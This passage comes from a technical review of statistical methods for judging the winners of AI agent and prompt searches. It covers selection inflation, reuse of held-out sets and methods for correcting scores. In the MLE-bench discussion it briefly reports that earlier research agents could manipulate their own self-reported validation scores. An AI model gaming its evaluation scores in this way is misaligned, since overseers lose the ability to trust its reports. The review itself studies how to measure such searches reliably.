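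Rewriting the harness was more useful on long games. On ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when it could revise its harness during play, compared with 43.3 when it could only refine its attempts. But the agent adapted to each game separately and the researchers scored it on that same game, so the result doesn't measure transfer to other games.

### Research agents on MLE-bench

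MLE-bench tests agents that write machine learning programs for past Kaggle competitions. An agent typically tries many programs and submits the one with the best validation score. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) compared several search strategies and raised the share of attempts that won a medal from 39.6% to 47.7% on an easier subset of the benchmark.

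They also found that choosing the final program by its test score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points. This estimates selection loss and doesn't directly measure how inflated the validation scores were. The estimate is probably too high, because the same test score is used both to choose the program and to evaluate it, so some of the extra medals would go to programs that were lucky on the test set.

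Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) followed up in *AIRA2* with an experiment on why long searches stop improving. In earlier systems, agents split the data themselves and reported their own validation scores. The new system fixes the split in advance and hides the labels. It uses 10% of the labelled data to guide the search and another 10% only to choose the final program.

The researchers measured each agent's percentile rank among the competition's entries, where 100 is best. With self-reported scores, the average rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With the new protocol, it rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period. By these figures, the new protocol's advantage was 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72, although the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4. Choosing the final program by test score would have added only about 4 points.

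Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that evaluation noise caused the earlier decline and that agents were not overfitting to the data. Test performance was almost the same whether they chose the final program by the score that guided the search or by its score on the unused 10%. It also kept rising when they chose by the search score. This is good evidence against overfitting severe enough to make the final program worse.

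It doesn't show that the winning score was accurate, since true quality and inflation can rise together, as they did for GEPA on TREC. The word "noise" also covers several problems here, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The new protocol removed lucky data splits, stopped agents from manipulating their own scores, and prevented some bugs, such as one that produced perfect validation scores.

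Learning from earlier scores still helped. A version that wrote each program from scratch and kept the best one reached a percentile rank of only 65.2 after 72 hours.

### Variation when nobody picks a winner

Two studies from August 2026 measured how much results change without any selection among candidates. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the same untrained copy of Qwen3-8B twice on 200 maths problems. Both runs always picked the most likely next token, which should in principle give the same answers, but six problems went from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong.

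The main cause of the changed results was batching, in which a server processes several requests together. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time reduced changed results from 16 to 4. If 7.5% of results change between runs, as in the first comparison, the difference between two scores on 100 problems has a standard error of about 2.7 points. A search could therefore record an improvement just by retesting the same agent.

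Xu and colleagues then trained the model on its own answers, keeping those that agreed with a majority vote. Three training runs that differed only in their random seed changed its accuracy on competition maths problems by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points. Anyone who had run only the first would have reported a small gain. Training on a stronger model's answers gave gains of 13.0 to 15.8 points, far outside the variation between seeds.

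Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, found similar variation in web-browsing agents that write notes after each task and consult them later. They tested two such methods on three benchmarks, with three runs of each. The standard deviation between runs was larger with notes than without them in 17 of 24 comparisons. A standard deviation from three runs is very imprecise, so the overall pattern is stronger evidence than any single comparison. On tasks involving the software platform GitLab, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without notes and 7.8 points with a method called ReasoningBank.

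Because of this variation, publishing only the best run overstates performance. If scores vary roughly normally between runs, the best of three runs on the GitLab tasks would on average be about 1.7 points too high without notes and 2.8 points too high with ReasoningBank.

Task order also mattered. On WebArena, the main benchmark, ReasoningBank raised the success rate by a statistically insignificant 1.5 points in the usual easier-first order but lowered it by 4.5 points in shuffled orders. Ye and colleagues found that agents had written notes with plausible but unusable advice, such as calling an API when they could only use a browser. Giving the model that writes the notes clearer instructions and more feedback recovered 31% of the loss. ReasoningBank failed to transfer to a different task order, and more precise scoring would not have fixed that.

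### Do larger selection sets lead to better agents?

Larger selection sets consistently reduced inflation, but they improved the returned agent only in some experiments. In Hu and Tang's pre-registered loops, increasing the set from 16 to 256 items raised the held-out gain on TREC by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K the difference was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2, so the data are consistent with either no benefit or a useful one. With the larger set, MIPROv2's real gain on TREC nearly doubled, while GEPA's gains barely changed.

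The experiments disagree partly because they held different things constant. The loops and MIPROv2 tested about the same number of candidates with 16 selection items as with 256, so the larger set required 16 times as many evaluations. GEPA had a fixed number of evaluations. After 2,250 of them, its pool contained 91 programs with the 16-item set but only 9 with the 256-item set. The smaller set allowed GEPA to search far more, but made each choice less reliable.

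The extra search did not help GEPA either. On TREC, the held-out gain was 18.5 points with 91 programs and 19.0 with 9, likely because the first few rewrites had already found most of the available improvement. When the same Qwen3.5-4B model rewrote its own instruction in the simple loop, the first round produced 90% to 112% of the final gain, and results were about the same for every selection-set size. With the older Qwen2.5 models on TREC, the first round produced only 38% to 54%, so later choices and accurate scores mattered more.

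MIPROv2 also used the newer model, but it could choose only from instructions written at the start. In three of its ten runs with 16 items, six to nine candidates tied for the best score, and it kept the first, which was the original program. More items would have helped separate these candidates.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* recommends using almost all of a fixed budget for more items on tasks where accuracy is already close to its ceiling. On a task with more room for improvement, testing more candidates kept helping even though the prompts were very similar. GEPA's results on TREC don't fit this rule, because there was plenty of room for improvement at the start, yet ten times as many programs added nothing. Room for improvement may matter less than whether the search is still producing better candidates.

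## Can the same held-out set be used many times?

The safest check on a winning agent is a held-out set that nobody uses until the search is over. By then the search has settled on one agent, so the score is unbiased however many candidates the search tried and however their scores guided it. This check needs extra labels, and many more of them if the labels are weak. Yin and colleagues held out 458 GPQA questions. For an agent with 45% accuracy, full labels on that many questions give a standard error of 2.3 points, while complementary labels give 5.4. Reducing the error to 2.3 points would take about 2,500 complementary labels.

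The gain over the starting agent is just as hard to measure. For two agents as similar as the pair in the earlier example, the difference between their scores on 458 questions has a standard error of 2.1 points with full labels and 5.1 points with complementary labels. With complementary labels, a true gain of 5 points would be hard to tell from no gain.

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), the search chose a prompt on 24 validation tasks, and the final test used a sealed set of 500 tasks on topics that were not used in the search. The average test score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the validation tasks. The paper attributes the difference to selection from a small sample with a noisy judge.

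Many teams have far fewer tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system whose held-out sets mostly contained four to eight cases, so a single case changed the pass rate by 12 to 25 points. On the largest set, which had 19 cases, a round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 10.5 points. The paper treats the similar gain of 11.1 points on the 81 training cases as good evidence that the improvement was real. But 10.5 points on 19 cases is a net change of two cases, which could easily be luck.

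A held-out set can give biased scores from its second use onward. If someone resumes the search after a disappointing first result, the next winner depends on the first held-out score. Using fresh questions for every check would avoid this, but dividing the 458 questions among ten checks would leave only about 46 for each, with a standard error of 7.4 points for full labels and 17 for complementary ones.

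### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout, a method for reusing a held-out set. The analyst has free access to a separate training set (in an agent search, the selection set) but can access the held-out set only through Thresholdout. Before starting, the operator chooses a threshold, an amount of noise and a budget.

1. The analyst submits a candidate, and the software scores it on both sets.
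2. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold plus some random noise, the software returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the scores roughly agree.
3. Otherwise, the software returns the held-out score with fresh noise added, draws new noise for the threshold and deducts one from the budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the software stops answering.

The boosting attack combines small amounts of information about individual questions, and the noise hides that information. Under differential privacy, the formal version of this protection, replacing any one held-out question with another changes the probability of any given set of released scores by at most a fixed factor, here exp(2B/(σn)) for n questions, a budget of B and noise of scale σ. When this factor is close to 1, the scores reveal almost nothing about any particular question, so an analyst can't use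 them to build a candidate that suits these questions better than new ones. The factor grows with the budget because every released score reveals some information about the questions.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen error of the truth until the training score has been badly wrong B times. The number of held-out questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A large enough set of n questions can therefore evaluate a number of candidates exponential in n, provided that the analyst overfits the training set fewer than about n² times.

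A test of Thresholdout used synthetic data with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 attributes unrelated to the yes-or-no label. An analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the ordinary held-out set, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout and a threshold of 4 points, the classifier essentially did not overfit to the held-out set, and the reported accuracy was off by up to 4 points. When 20 attributes did carry information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

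These settings used less noise than the proof requires. The guarantee needs more labelled data than an agent search can realistically collect. If a search checks 100 candidates and needs every answer to be within 10 points of the truth, with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1.4 million fully labelled questions, even with a budget of one.

Thresholdout is also hard to use on small sets. If the selection and held-out sets each have 88 fully labelled questions, the two scores of an agent with 45% accuracy differ by chance, with a standard error of 7.5 points. With a threshold of 4 points, about 60% of such candidates would use budget even if none had overfitted. A threshold of 15 points would avoid most of these false alarms but miss most inflation smaller than that. With complementary labels, the threshold would have to be about 35 points to avoid most false alarms.

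### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt made the problem easier by not reporting a score for every candidate. Their leaderboard, the Ladder, shows only the best score so far. It updates this score only when a new candidate beats it by more than a fixed step, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of that step. Otherwise, the analyst learns only that the candidate was not clearly better.

With a step of 5 points, the display can change only about 20 times. That leaves few enough possible histories for the union bound to cover. A smaller step allows more histories, and a larger one makes the display coarser. The best compromise for k candidates gives an error of order

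(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The Ladder's error bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, unlike the √(k/n) error of ordinary score reporting. The Ladder guarantees that the displayed score is close to the true quality of the best candidate so far, but it gives no estimate for a candidate that sets no record. It therefore avoids the hardness results for adaptive analysis, which apply to methods that must answer every question.

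Blum and Hardt also proposed a version without a fixed step, in which a new candidate must beat the record by at least one standard error of the difference. They reran a Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions and 3,600 public test examples under this rule, and only a few places changed in the top ten. Under the boosting attack, with 4,000 labels, the bias was no larger than we would expect from ordinary ranking luck.

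The Ladder is much weaker on small sets. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack on it using about 40 leaderboard examples and 1,000 attributes, none of them truly related to the outcome. The attacker submits one model per attribute, keeps the last attribute to set a record, and then tries adding each of the others in turn. After ten rounds, the leaderboard showed a prediction error of about 0.4, when the true figure was close to 1. An agent search that keeps every record-setting edit and builds on it follows much the same procedure, although with far fewer attempts. Chaibub Neto and colleagues reduced the leak by releasing an average over random resamples of the leaderboard data instead of the exact score.

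Hardt later added random noise to both the comparison and the released score, which reduces the error to order n^(−0.4), ignoring logarithms. He also proved that no leaderboard whose new records stay very close to the actual scores can achieve an error better than n^(−1/3). The proof suggests a practical attack. Random submissions soon stop setting records, but an attacker who knows the answers to some easy questions can get them wrong at first, then correct a few at a time to keep setting records. In Hardt's simulations, noise of about three times the scores' standard error mostly neutralised an attack of this kind. For an agent with 45% accuracy on 88 questions, that would be 16 percentage points of noise with full labels and 37 with complementary ones, too much for the scores to guide a search.

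The Ladder also weakens when one participant controls several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same problem arises when parallel runs of an agent search share one held-out set and pool their results.

The table compares how many questions each guarantee requires for 100 candidates, with an error of at most 10 points at 95% confidence. The complementary labels are for four-option questions.

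| Method | Full labels | Complementary labels |
|---|---|---|
| One shared set, candidates fixed in advance | 415 | 3,700 |
| The Ladder (best score only) | 34,000 | 980,000 |
| Fresh questions for every candidate | 41,500 | 373,000 |
| Thresholdout with a budget of one | 1.4 million | 12 million |

These numbers come from loose proofs, so smaller sets may well be safe in practice. But at this scale, the Ladder's guarantee needs almost as many questions as testing on fresh ones, and with complementary labels it needs more. With 500 full labels, it would only guarantee that the best score is within about 42 points of the truth.

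*Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar rule in a real agent search. The agents wrote advice for themselves while working through about 1,000 software tasks per code repository. New advice became permanent only if it raised the success rate on a fixed panel of 50 tasks by at least 2 percentage points. Each task was run three times, so this meant at least three extra successes in 150 runs.

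Across 12 combinations of model and repository, these agents gained 14.9 points on 100 sealed tasks, while agents that kept all their advice gained 0.9 points. In a separate test with one model and one repository, the final success rate was 80.0% without a panel, 85.0% with a panel of 10 tasks, and 92.3% with a panel of 50. Because the main comparison is with keeping everything, we can't tell from it whether a 2-point margin is better than accepting any measured improvement.

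Li and colleagues also prove an error bound that accounts for reuse of the panel. With their assumed task variance and 100 proposals, the first accepted change could still lower the true success rate by about 12 points under this bound, and the seventh by about 35. The sealed tasks are much more informative, showing that the true final gain is at most 4.8 points below the measured gain.

### Checking a guess

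Rogers and colleagues found that worst-case guarantees for noisy answers often require more data than drawing a fresh sample for every check. In their alternative, Guess and Check, the analyst guesses each answer by any method, and the software uses the held-out set only to test the guess.

1. Without using the held-out set, the analyst guesses a score and a margin, such as 50% give or take 20 points.
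2. The software computes the held-out score and a margin that is valid despite all the earlier answers.
3. If the held-out interval lies entirely inside the guessed one, the software returns the guess unchanged.
4. If not, it returns a rounded held-out score with the guessed margin, and later checks become stricter.

All the intervals that the software returns contain the true values with at least the chosen probability, however the analyst made the guesses. When a guess passes, the analyst learns only that it passed, so the width of the intervals depends mainly on how often guesses fail. In simulations with up to 40,000 queries, most of them not adaptive, the method did better than using fresh samples once the dataset had about 2,000 items.

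Guess and Check is the only one of these methods that guarantees anything useful with a few hundred full labels. With 458 held-out questions and the simplest version of the check, if no guess has failed, the held-out margin for the thirtieth candidate is about 11 points with full labels and about 34 with complementary labels. With 88 questions, the margins are 26 and 77 points. The guessed margin has to be wider than these, because the guess won't match the held-out score exactly.

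An inflated selection score is a poor guess. In the earlier example of 30 candidates, average inflation was 8 points with full labels and 24 with complementary labels, so the winner's raw score would often fail the check. Subtracting the expected inflation first would make the score pass more often.

### Testing each edit before accepting it

Some searches only require deciding whether an edited agent should replace the current one. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats this decision as a betting game. The software runs both agents on the same questions and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, at the default settings, multiplies this by 1.5 whenever only the edited agent is right and by 0.5 whenever only the current one is. It accepts the edit if the wealth reaches 20 and keeps the current agent if the questions run out first.

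If the edit is not an improvement, each bet is fair or unfavourable. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, even though the software checks after every question and stops as soon as it reaches 20.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that revised their own prompts. The same 40 questions were reused to decide whether to accept each change, and 120 separate questions were used to audit those decisions. In one set of runs, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on the audit questions. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful instruction and used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose 57 points under both rules. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it rose 74 points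 under PACE and 54 under greedy acceptance, but the greedy results varied so much over five runs that this difference could be due to chance.

Other runs had no large improvement to find, and the models' replies were random. On the same maths test, greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% failed the audit, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE made almost no changes and stayed at the starting level. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did about as well as PACE in both settings, so most of the benefit probably came from requiring stronger evidence rather than from the betting method.

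The planted improvement was also very large. When ZayxShawn reduced it to about 18 points, PACE captured 14 of those points. Searches that depend on small steps would lose more, which fits Hu and Tang's finding that stricter rules did not improve whole runs.

At PACE's default settings, the wealth tends to grow only if the edited agent wins at least 63% of the questions on which exactly one agent is right. If exactly one agent is right on 20% of questions, this requires a true gain of more than 5 points. We estimate that detecting a gain of 10 points would typically take about 115 fully labelled questions. With complementary labels, it would take about 700, even with a better choice of bet.

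The guarantee assumes that the questions were not used to produce the edit. If the designing model has fitted the edit to the same 40 questions, the bets favour the edit even when it is no real improvement, and the 1-in-20 limit no longer holds. ZayxShawn acknowledges this and leaves the effect of reuse as "an empirical matter".

The limit also applies to each candidate separately. Even with fresh questions for each edit, PACE could accept up to five of 100 useless edits on average. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) instead controls an error rate across rounds, and reports higher final scores than PACE. The paper notes that many methods for controlling errors over a series of tests assume independence, which is hard to satisfy when one round's results shape the next candidate. Other methods allow any dependence but require each test to be valid on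 its own, and reusing questions can violate that requirement too.

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a further gate, which penalises edits that break tasks the agent could already solve. This catches damage that an average score can hide, but only on the tasks in the set.

### What a few hundred labels can still do

Reuse does less harm if each check reveals very little. Dwork and colleagues describe a second method, SparseValidate, which returns only yes or no and stops after a set number of alarms. An alarm could mean, for instance, that the held-out score is at least 15 points below the selection score. Limiting the answers the search can receive reduces the margin of error that the union bound gives for every held-out score.

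The table gives these margins for 458 questions with 95% confidence. The search receives nothing from the held-out set except the answers listed.

| Use of the held-out set | Full labels | Complementary labels |
|---|---|---|
| One final score | 6.3 points | 19 points |
| Five pass-or-fail checks | 8.8 points | 26 points |
| Thirty pass-or-fail checks, stopping at the second alarm | 10.4 points | 31 points |
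| Thirty pass-or-fail checks with no limit on alarms | 16 points | 49 points |
| Five exact scores | 18 points | 53 points |
| Thirty exact scores | 45 points | 134 points |

With full labels, a few pass-or-fail checks weaken the guarantee only slightly. Thirty exact scores leave almost no guarantee, and with complementary labels even five leave very little. Real searches will usually overfit much less than these limits allow, but the limits are still a reason to withhold detail. The system in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* hides which held-out cases failed and reports only the total pass rate after each iteration. A pass-or-fail answer would leak less information, and Bertran and colleagues found that one-bit feedback did not hurt their research agents on large validation sets.

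Every look at a held-out score that affects the search counts as a use of the held-out set. This includes cases where an engineer reads the score and then changes the designing model's instructions.

We could also rotate the questions by dividing all 458 into five blocks and using each block for one check, so that no clues build up from one check to the next. Each block gives a standard error of 5.2 points with full labels and 12 points with complementary labels. We can add blocks to the selection set after using them. But if we pick the best of several candidates on a single block, selection bias inflates the winner's score on that block.

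With so few labels, it makes sense to keep most of them unseen for one final score and use the rest to watch for large failures. Setting aside 88 of the 458 questions for monitoring raises the standard error of the final score only from 2.3 to 2.6 points with full labels, and from 5.4 to 6.0 points with complementary labels.

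## How can a winner's score be corrected or given a valid interval?

Fresh labels are the safest way to find out how good a winner is. If they are unavailable, statistical methods can correct the existing score or at least give it a valid margin of error. Each method below is applied to the same winner, which scored 72% in a search with 30 candidates. The candidates' scores average 45%, and each score has a standard error of 12.4 points.

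### Why the usual interval misses

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from 48% to 96%. If we choose a candidate before scoring it, this kind of interval contains its true quality 95% of the time. It misses 2.5% of the time because the score is too high and 2.5% because the score is too low.

If all N candidates are equally good and have independent errors, the winner is the one with the largest error. Its 95% interval contains its true score only if no candidate's error is more than 1.96 standard errors too high. The probability of this is 0.975^N, ignoring the tiny chance that every score is far too low, which gives 78% for ten candidates, 47% for 30 and 28% for 50. With two candidates, coverage is still 95%, because the winner's score is too high more often but too low less often, and the two effects offset each other. If the 30 candidates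 have a true spread of 5 points, coverage is about 56%.

Coverage falls more slowly if the candidates answer the same questions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated equally good candidates on 500 shared questions. Coverage fell from 95.7% with one candidate to 49.3% with 50. With 50 candidates, every interval that missed did so because it was centred too high. The intervals were wider than they needed to be, since their standard error was 1.58 times the real variation in the winning score.

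Weak labels also make the standard error easy to underestimate. Someone who has only the winner's score would probably use 72% as the accuracy in the standard error formula, which gives 9.3 points instead of 12.4. The resulting interval runs from 54% to 90% and misses the true value even more often.

### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is to pull every score towards the average before using it. In the version that Berman and colleagues tested,

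corrected score = average + reliability × (score − average).

With a true spread of 5 points, the reliability is 0.14, so the winner's corrected score is 45 + 0.14 × 27, or about 49%. The same model gives a 95% range of 40% to 58%.

The number of candidates does not appear in the formula. A larger search tends to produce a higher winning score, which the formula reduces by more. But among candidates that score 72%, the average true quality is the same whether the search tried ten candidates or 1,000.

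Tweedie's formula, which the statistician Bradley Efron applied to selection bias in 2011, does not require true quality to follow a normal distribution. If f(x) is the density of scores at x, and errors are normal with standard deviation e, then

corrected score = x + e² × (slope of ln f at x).

Above the peak, higher scores are rarer, so the slope is negative and the correction lowers the score. If the scores follow a normal curve with a variance of 179, the slope at 72% is −27/179. Multiplying by an error variance of 154 gives a correction of −23 points, which again brings the score to 49%. We could estimate the slope from the data if we had thousands of scores, but with 30, the estimate near the top depends on two or three candidates.

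The simpler formula needs an estimate of the true spread, which is very uncertain with only 30 noisy scores. In nearly a third of searches like this one, the scores would vary less than expected from error alone. The estimated spread is then zero, and every candidate gets a corrected score of 45%. If the estimated variance is one standard error too high, the winner's corrected score is 54%. Data from earlier searches on similar tasks would help estimate the spread more precisely.

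A wrong assumption about the shape of the distribution can do more damage. Suppose 29 candidates are truly at 44% and one is at 75%. The true spread is about 5.6 points, so the formula pulls a score of 72% back to about 50%. If the winner is the 75% candidate, its corrected score is 25 points too low. Berman and colleagues warn about this case. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) make the more general point in *Inference on Winners* that shrinkage with a normal model removes the winner's curse only if true quality follows that model. In their simulations of choosing US neighbourhoods by estimated economic mobility, shrinkage reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

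### Intervals that cover every candidate at once

A simultaneous method makes no assumption about how quality is distributed. It builds an interval for each of the 30 candidates, wide enough that at least 95% of the time every interval, including the winner's, contains its candidate's true quality.

The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, applies the union bound to normal errors. Each interval may miss the true accuracy only 0.17% of the time (5% divided by 30), so it must extend 3.14 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. For our winner this is 39 points, which gives an interval of 33% to 100% for its true accuracy.

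Andrews and colleagues describe a slightly narrower version, called a projection interval, that uses the correlations between the candidates' errors. If the candidates share half their error variance, the margin falls only from 39 points to about 37. Neither version narrows when one candidate is far ahead, although selection then causes hardly any bias.

### Conditioning on having won

Andrews and colleagues also developed a method that accounts for the winner's lead. Suppose the errors are independent and the runner-up scored 67%. The winner had to score above 67% to win, so its score follows a normal distribution cut off below 67%. For any assumed true quality, we can calculate how often a winning score would be 72% or more.

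- The lower end of the 95% interval is the true quality at which this happens 2.5% of the time.
- The upper end is the true quality at which it happens 97.5% of the time.
- The quality at which it happens half the time is a median-unbiased estimate, which is as likely to be too high as too low.

The table applies this method to our winner for three possible runners-up. (The normal model does not know that an accuracy can't be negative.)

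| Runner-up's score | Median-unbiased estimate | Conditional interval | Hybrid interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 40% to 96% | 40% to 97% |
| 67% | 54% | −43% to 94% | 26% to 94% |
| 71% | −34% | −496% to 83% | 25% to 84% |

The conditional interval is close to the usual one when the runner-up is far behind, but it is too wide to be useful when the runner-up is close. A candidate that scores 72% against a runner-up's 71% might be good, or it might be terrible and very lucky. A terrible candidate would rarely win, but if it did, its margin would probably be small. Because the interval is calculated only from cases where this candidate won, the rarity of such wins can't be used to rule out a very low true score.

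The problem is common because the top two of 30 similar candidates usually score close together. In this example, the typical gap is about 6 points, or half a standard error. Andrews and colleagues note that the conditional interval has infinite average length. In their simulations, it was reliably shorter than the projection interval only when the best option was more than four standard errors ahead of the others. When the options were close, the median-unbiased estimate was typically further from the truth than the uncorrected score.

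Their hybrid method first builds a simultaneous interval with 99.5% coverage, which for our winner has a lower limit of 25%. It then repeats the conditional calculation assuming that the true quality lies inside this interval, which rules out the absurdly low values. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) explains why the overall guarantee still holds. The first interval contains the true quality 99.5% of the time, and the second contains it in at least 95/99.5 of those cases, so the final coverage is at least 99.5% × 95/99.5 = 95%.

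The hybrid's guarantee is weaker in that its interval contains the true score 95% of the time on average over all winners, whereas a conditional interval does so for each candidate that might win, including a bad one that rarely does. The average guarantee seems enough for an agent search, where a particular candidate matters only if it wins.

Hybrid intervals were typically shorter than projection intervals in every case that Andrews and colleagues simulated with 10 or 50 options. When they applied their corrections to a fundraising experiment, the corrected estimates for the best treatment fell below the lower end of the usual interval. Berman and colleagues found the hybrid interval too cautious in some simulations. With yes-or-no outcomes and small samples, it contained the true value too rarely, which is a concern for a selection set of 88 questions.

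*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) argues that existing conditional intervals are too wide to be useful and proposes changing how the winner is selected. Its method picks the winner at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the scores. Because the top score no longer guarantees a win, winning is weaker evidence that a candidate was lucky, so the intervals can be narrower. The paper sets the amount of randomness to avoid lowering the quality of the selected candidate. A search would have to adopt this rule before picking a winner.

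### Correcting only for plausible winners

If ten of the 30 candidates had crashed on nearly every question, they could not have won by luck, so there would be no need to widen the interval to account for them. In *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022), Zrnic and Fithian use a small part of the permitted error to identify the candidates that could plausibly have won, then apply a simultaneous correction to those candidates only. The method does not need normal errors, whereas the conditional methods' intervals contained the true value too rarely in Zrnic and Fithian's experiments with small non-normal samples.

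With scores as noisy as in our example, a candidate at the bottom of the list could easily have come first on another set of questions, so we can't exclude any of the 30, and the interval is still about 39 points each way. Even when we can exclude some candidates, the hybrid may be the better choice. Hybrid intervals were narrower on average in every setting simulated in *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024).

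Both methods use part of their permitted error on a first step, so neither quite gives the usual interval when the winner is far ahead. Zrnic and Fithian's later method, in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), avoids this. It concentrates precision on the winner and its close rivals, and gives useful intervals for the rivals too. This would help someone choosing the cheapest of several agents near the top.

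### SIREN

Zhang and colleagues designed SIREN, a method for prompt and program searches. It starts after the search has finished and needs questions that the search has not used.

1. The search ends and leaves a fixed shortlist of candidates. Nobody may add to it or change it.
2. The software divides the unused questions at random into two halves and scores every candidate on the first half.
3. It turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. A candidate with score s gets a weight proportional to exp(s/τ), where the "temperature" τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scorers.
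4. It scores the candidates on the second half and takes the weighted average.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with ten different divisions and averages the results.

To compute the interval, the software calculates how much each question contributed to the final number, through both the second-half scores and the weights. It then multiplies these contributions by random normal numbers 2,000 times and measures how much the total varies. This form of bootstrap is fast because it never repeats the search.

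The weights prevent abrupt changes that the bootstrap doesn't account for. If the software instead picked the top scorer on each first half, a tiny change in scores could switch the choice to another candidate. In a simulation with two candidates of similar quality, 95% intervals for that version covered the true value as little as 89.8% of the time. With smooth weights, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

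The main experiments used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, 11 open-weight models, four search budgets and two search methods (random search and DSPy's prompt optimiser). The shortlists had ten or six candidates, and each subject had more than 1,000 unused questions. The "naive winner" is the highest score on those questions. The table shows each method's average error relative to a reference value for the weighted rule.

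| Subject and search method | Naive winner | SIREN |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.1 points | 0.0 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| Law, random search | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.0 | −0.2 |

The naive winner correctly indicated whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 109 of 176 cases, compared with 167 for SIREN.

This comparison heavily favours SIREN, because the reference value is the expected accuracy of SIREN's own rule, not of the top candidate. The experiments set τ to 1 and scores lie between 0 and 1, so the weights are almost equal. If one of ten candidates scores 40% and the rest score 30%, it gets a weight of only 11%. The rule is therefore close to deploying a random member of the shortlist. In our running example, its expected accuracy would be about 45%, compared with about 49% for the winner.

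For Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, with random search and the smallest budget, the winner's naive score was 32.4% and the reference was 21.3%. But when the researchers repeatedly picked the top candidate on one half of the questions and scored it on the other half, the average was 32.3%. Nearly all of the 11-point gap counted as error is therefore the true difference between the best candidate and a typical one.

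Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and also compare each method with its own target. In that comparison, the naive winner's score was too high by only 0.22 points on average, and both methods got the direction right in 165 of 176 cases. But 0.22 probably underestimates the inflation, because the calculation treats each candidate's score on the full set of questions as its true accuracy, including any luck in that score. An accuracy of 30% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.4 points, which could inflate the best score among ten similar candidates by a point or two. The MMLU-Pro results therefore don't establish how inflated the naive winner's score was.

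The simulations with equally good candidates are more informative because the weighted rule and the top candidate have the same true accuracy. On 500 questions, the naive winner's score was 1.5 points too high with three candidates and 4.0 points too high with 50, while SIREN's estimate was never off by more than 0.3 points. When the researchers compared two equally good systems, the one with 50 candidates had a higher top score than the one with three 94% of the time, so comparing top scores would mostly favor the system that searched more candidates.

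SIREN suits someone who wants to compare search methods fairly and is willing to deploy by the weighted rule. It is less suited to someone who will deploy the top candidate, because it evaluates the weighted rule, not that candidate. In ten repeated searches on the law questions, the returned candidates averaged 35.2% on separate test questions, compared with 34.4% for the weighted rule. If unused questions are available, scoring the chosen candidate on them once is simpler.

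### When does a correction change the decision?

Shrinkage can change which of the 30 candidates to keep only if some scores are noisier than others, but it also matters when we compare the winner with something outside the pool. Berman and colleagues call one such case "champion-challenger", where the winner must beat an existing option by enough to justify switching. Suppose the current agent is known to be right 47% of the time. The usual interval for our winner starts at 48%, which suggests a clear improvement. Under the normal model with a true spread of 5 points, however, the winner has only about a 65% chance of being better, and the expected gain is 2 points. If we deployed only agents above 60%, the winner's raw score would pass easily, but under the model its chance of meeting that standard is about 1%.

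Some corrections make the choice of winner worse. Picking the winner on 44 of the 88 questions and scoring it on the other 44 removes the bias. But choosing with half the questions lowers the winner's real lead from 3.8 points to 2.8, and the new score has a margin of error of 34 points each way. Cross-fitting repeats the process with the halves swapped and averages the two scores, which makes better use of the data. However, the two halves may pick different winners, in which case the average doesn't estimate either one's score.

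No correction was best for every purpose in the simulations by Berman and colleagues. Cross-fitting had the least bias when options were nearly equal, shrinkage often had the smallest typical error, and the uncorrected score was hard to improve on when one option was clearly ahead. In further simulations modelled on a commercial website-testing platform, where 82% of the changes had no effect, choosing by the uncorrected scores lost the least true performance, whatever the number of options.

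Correcting a winner's score can also hide a real improvement. Removing bias usually makes an estimate more variable, so a manager who insists on strong evidence may reject a winner that is truly better than the current option.

### Correlated candidates and adaptive search

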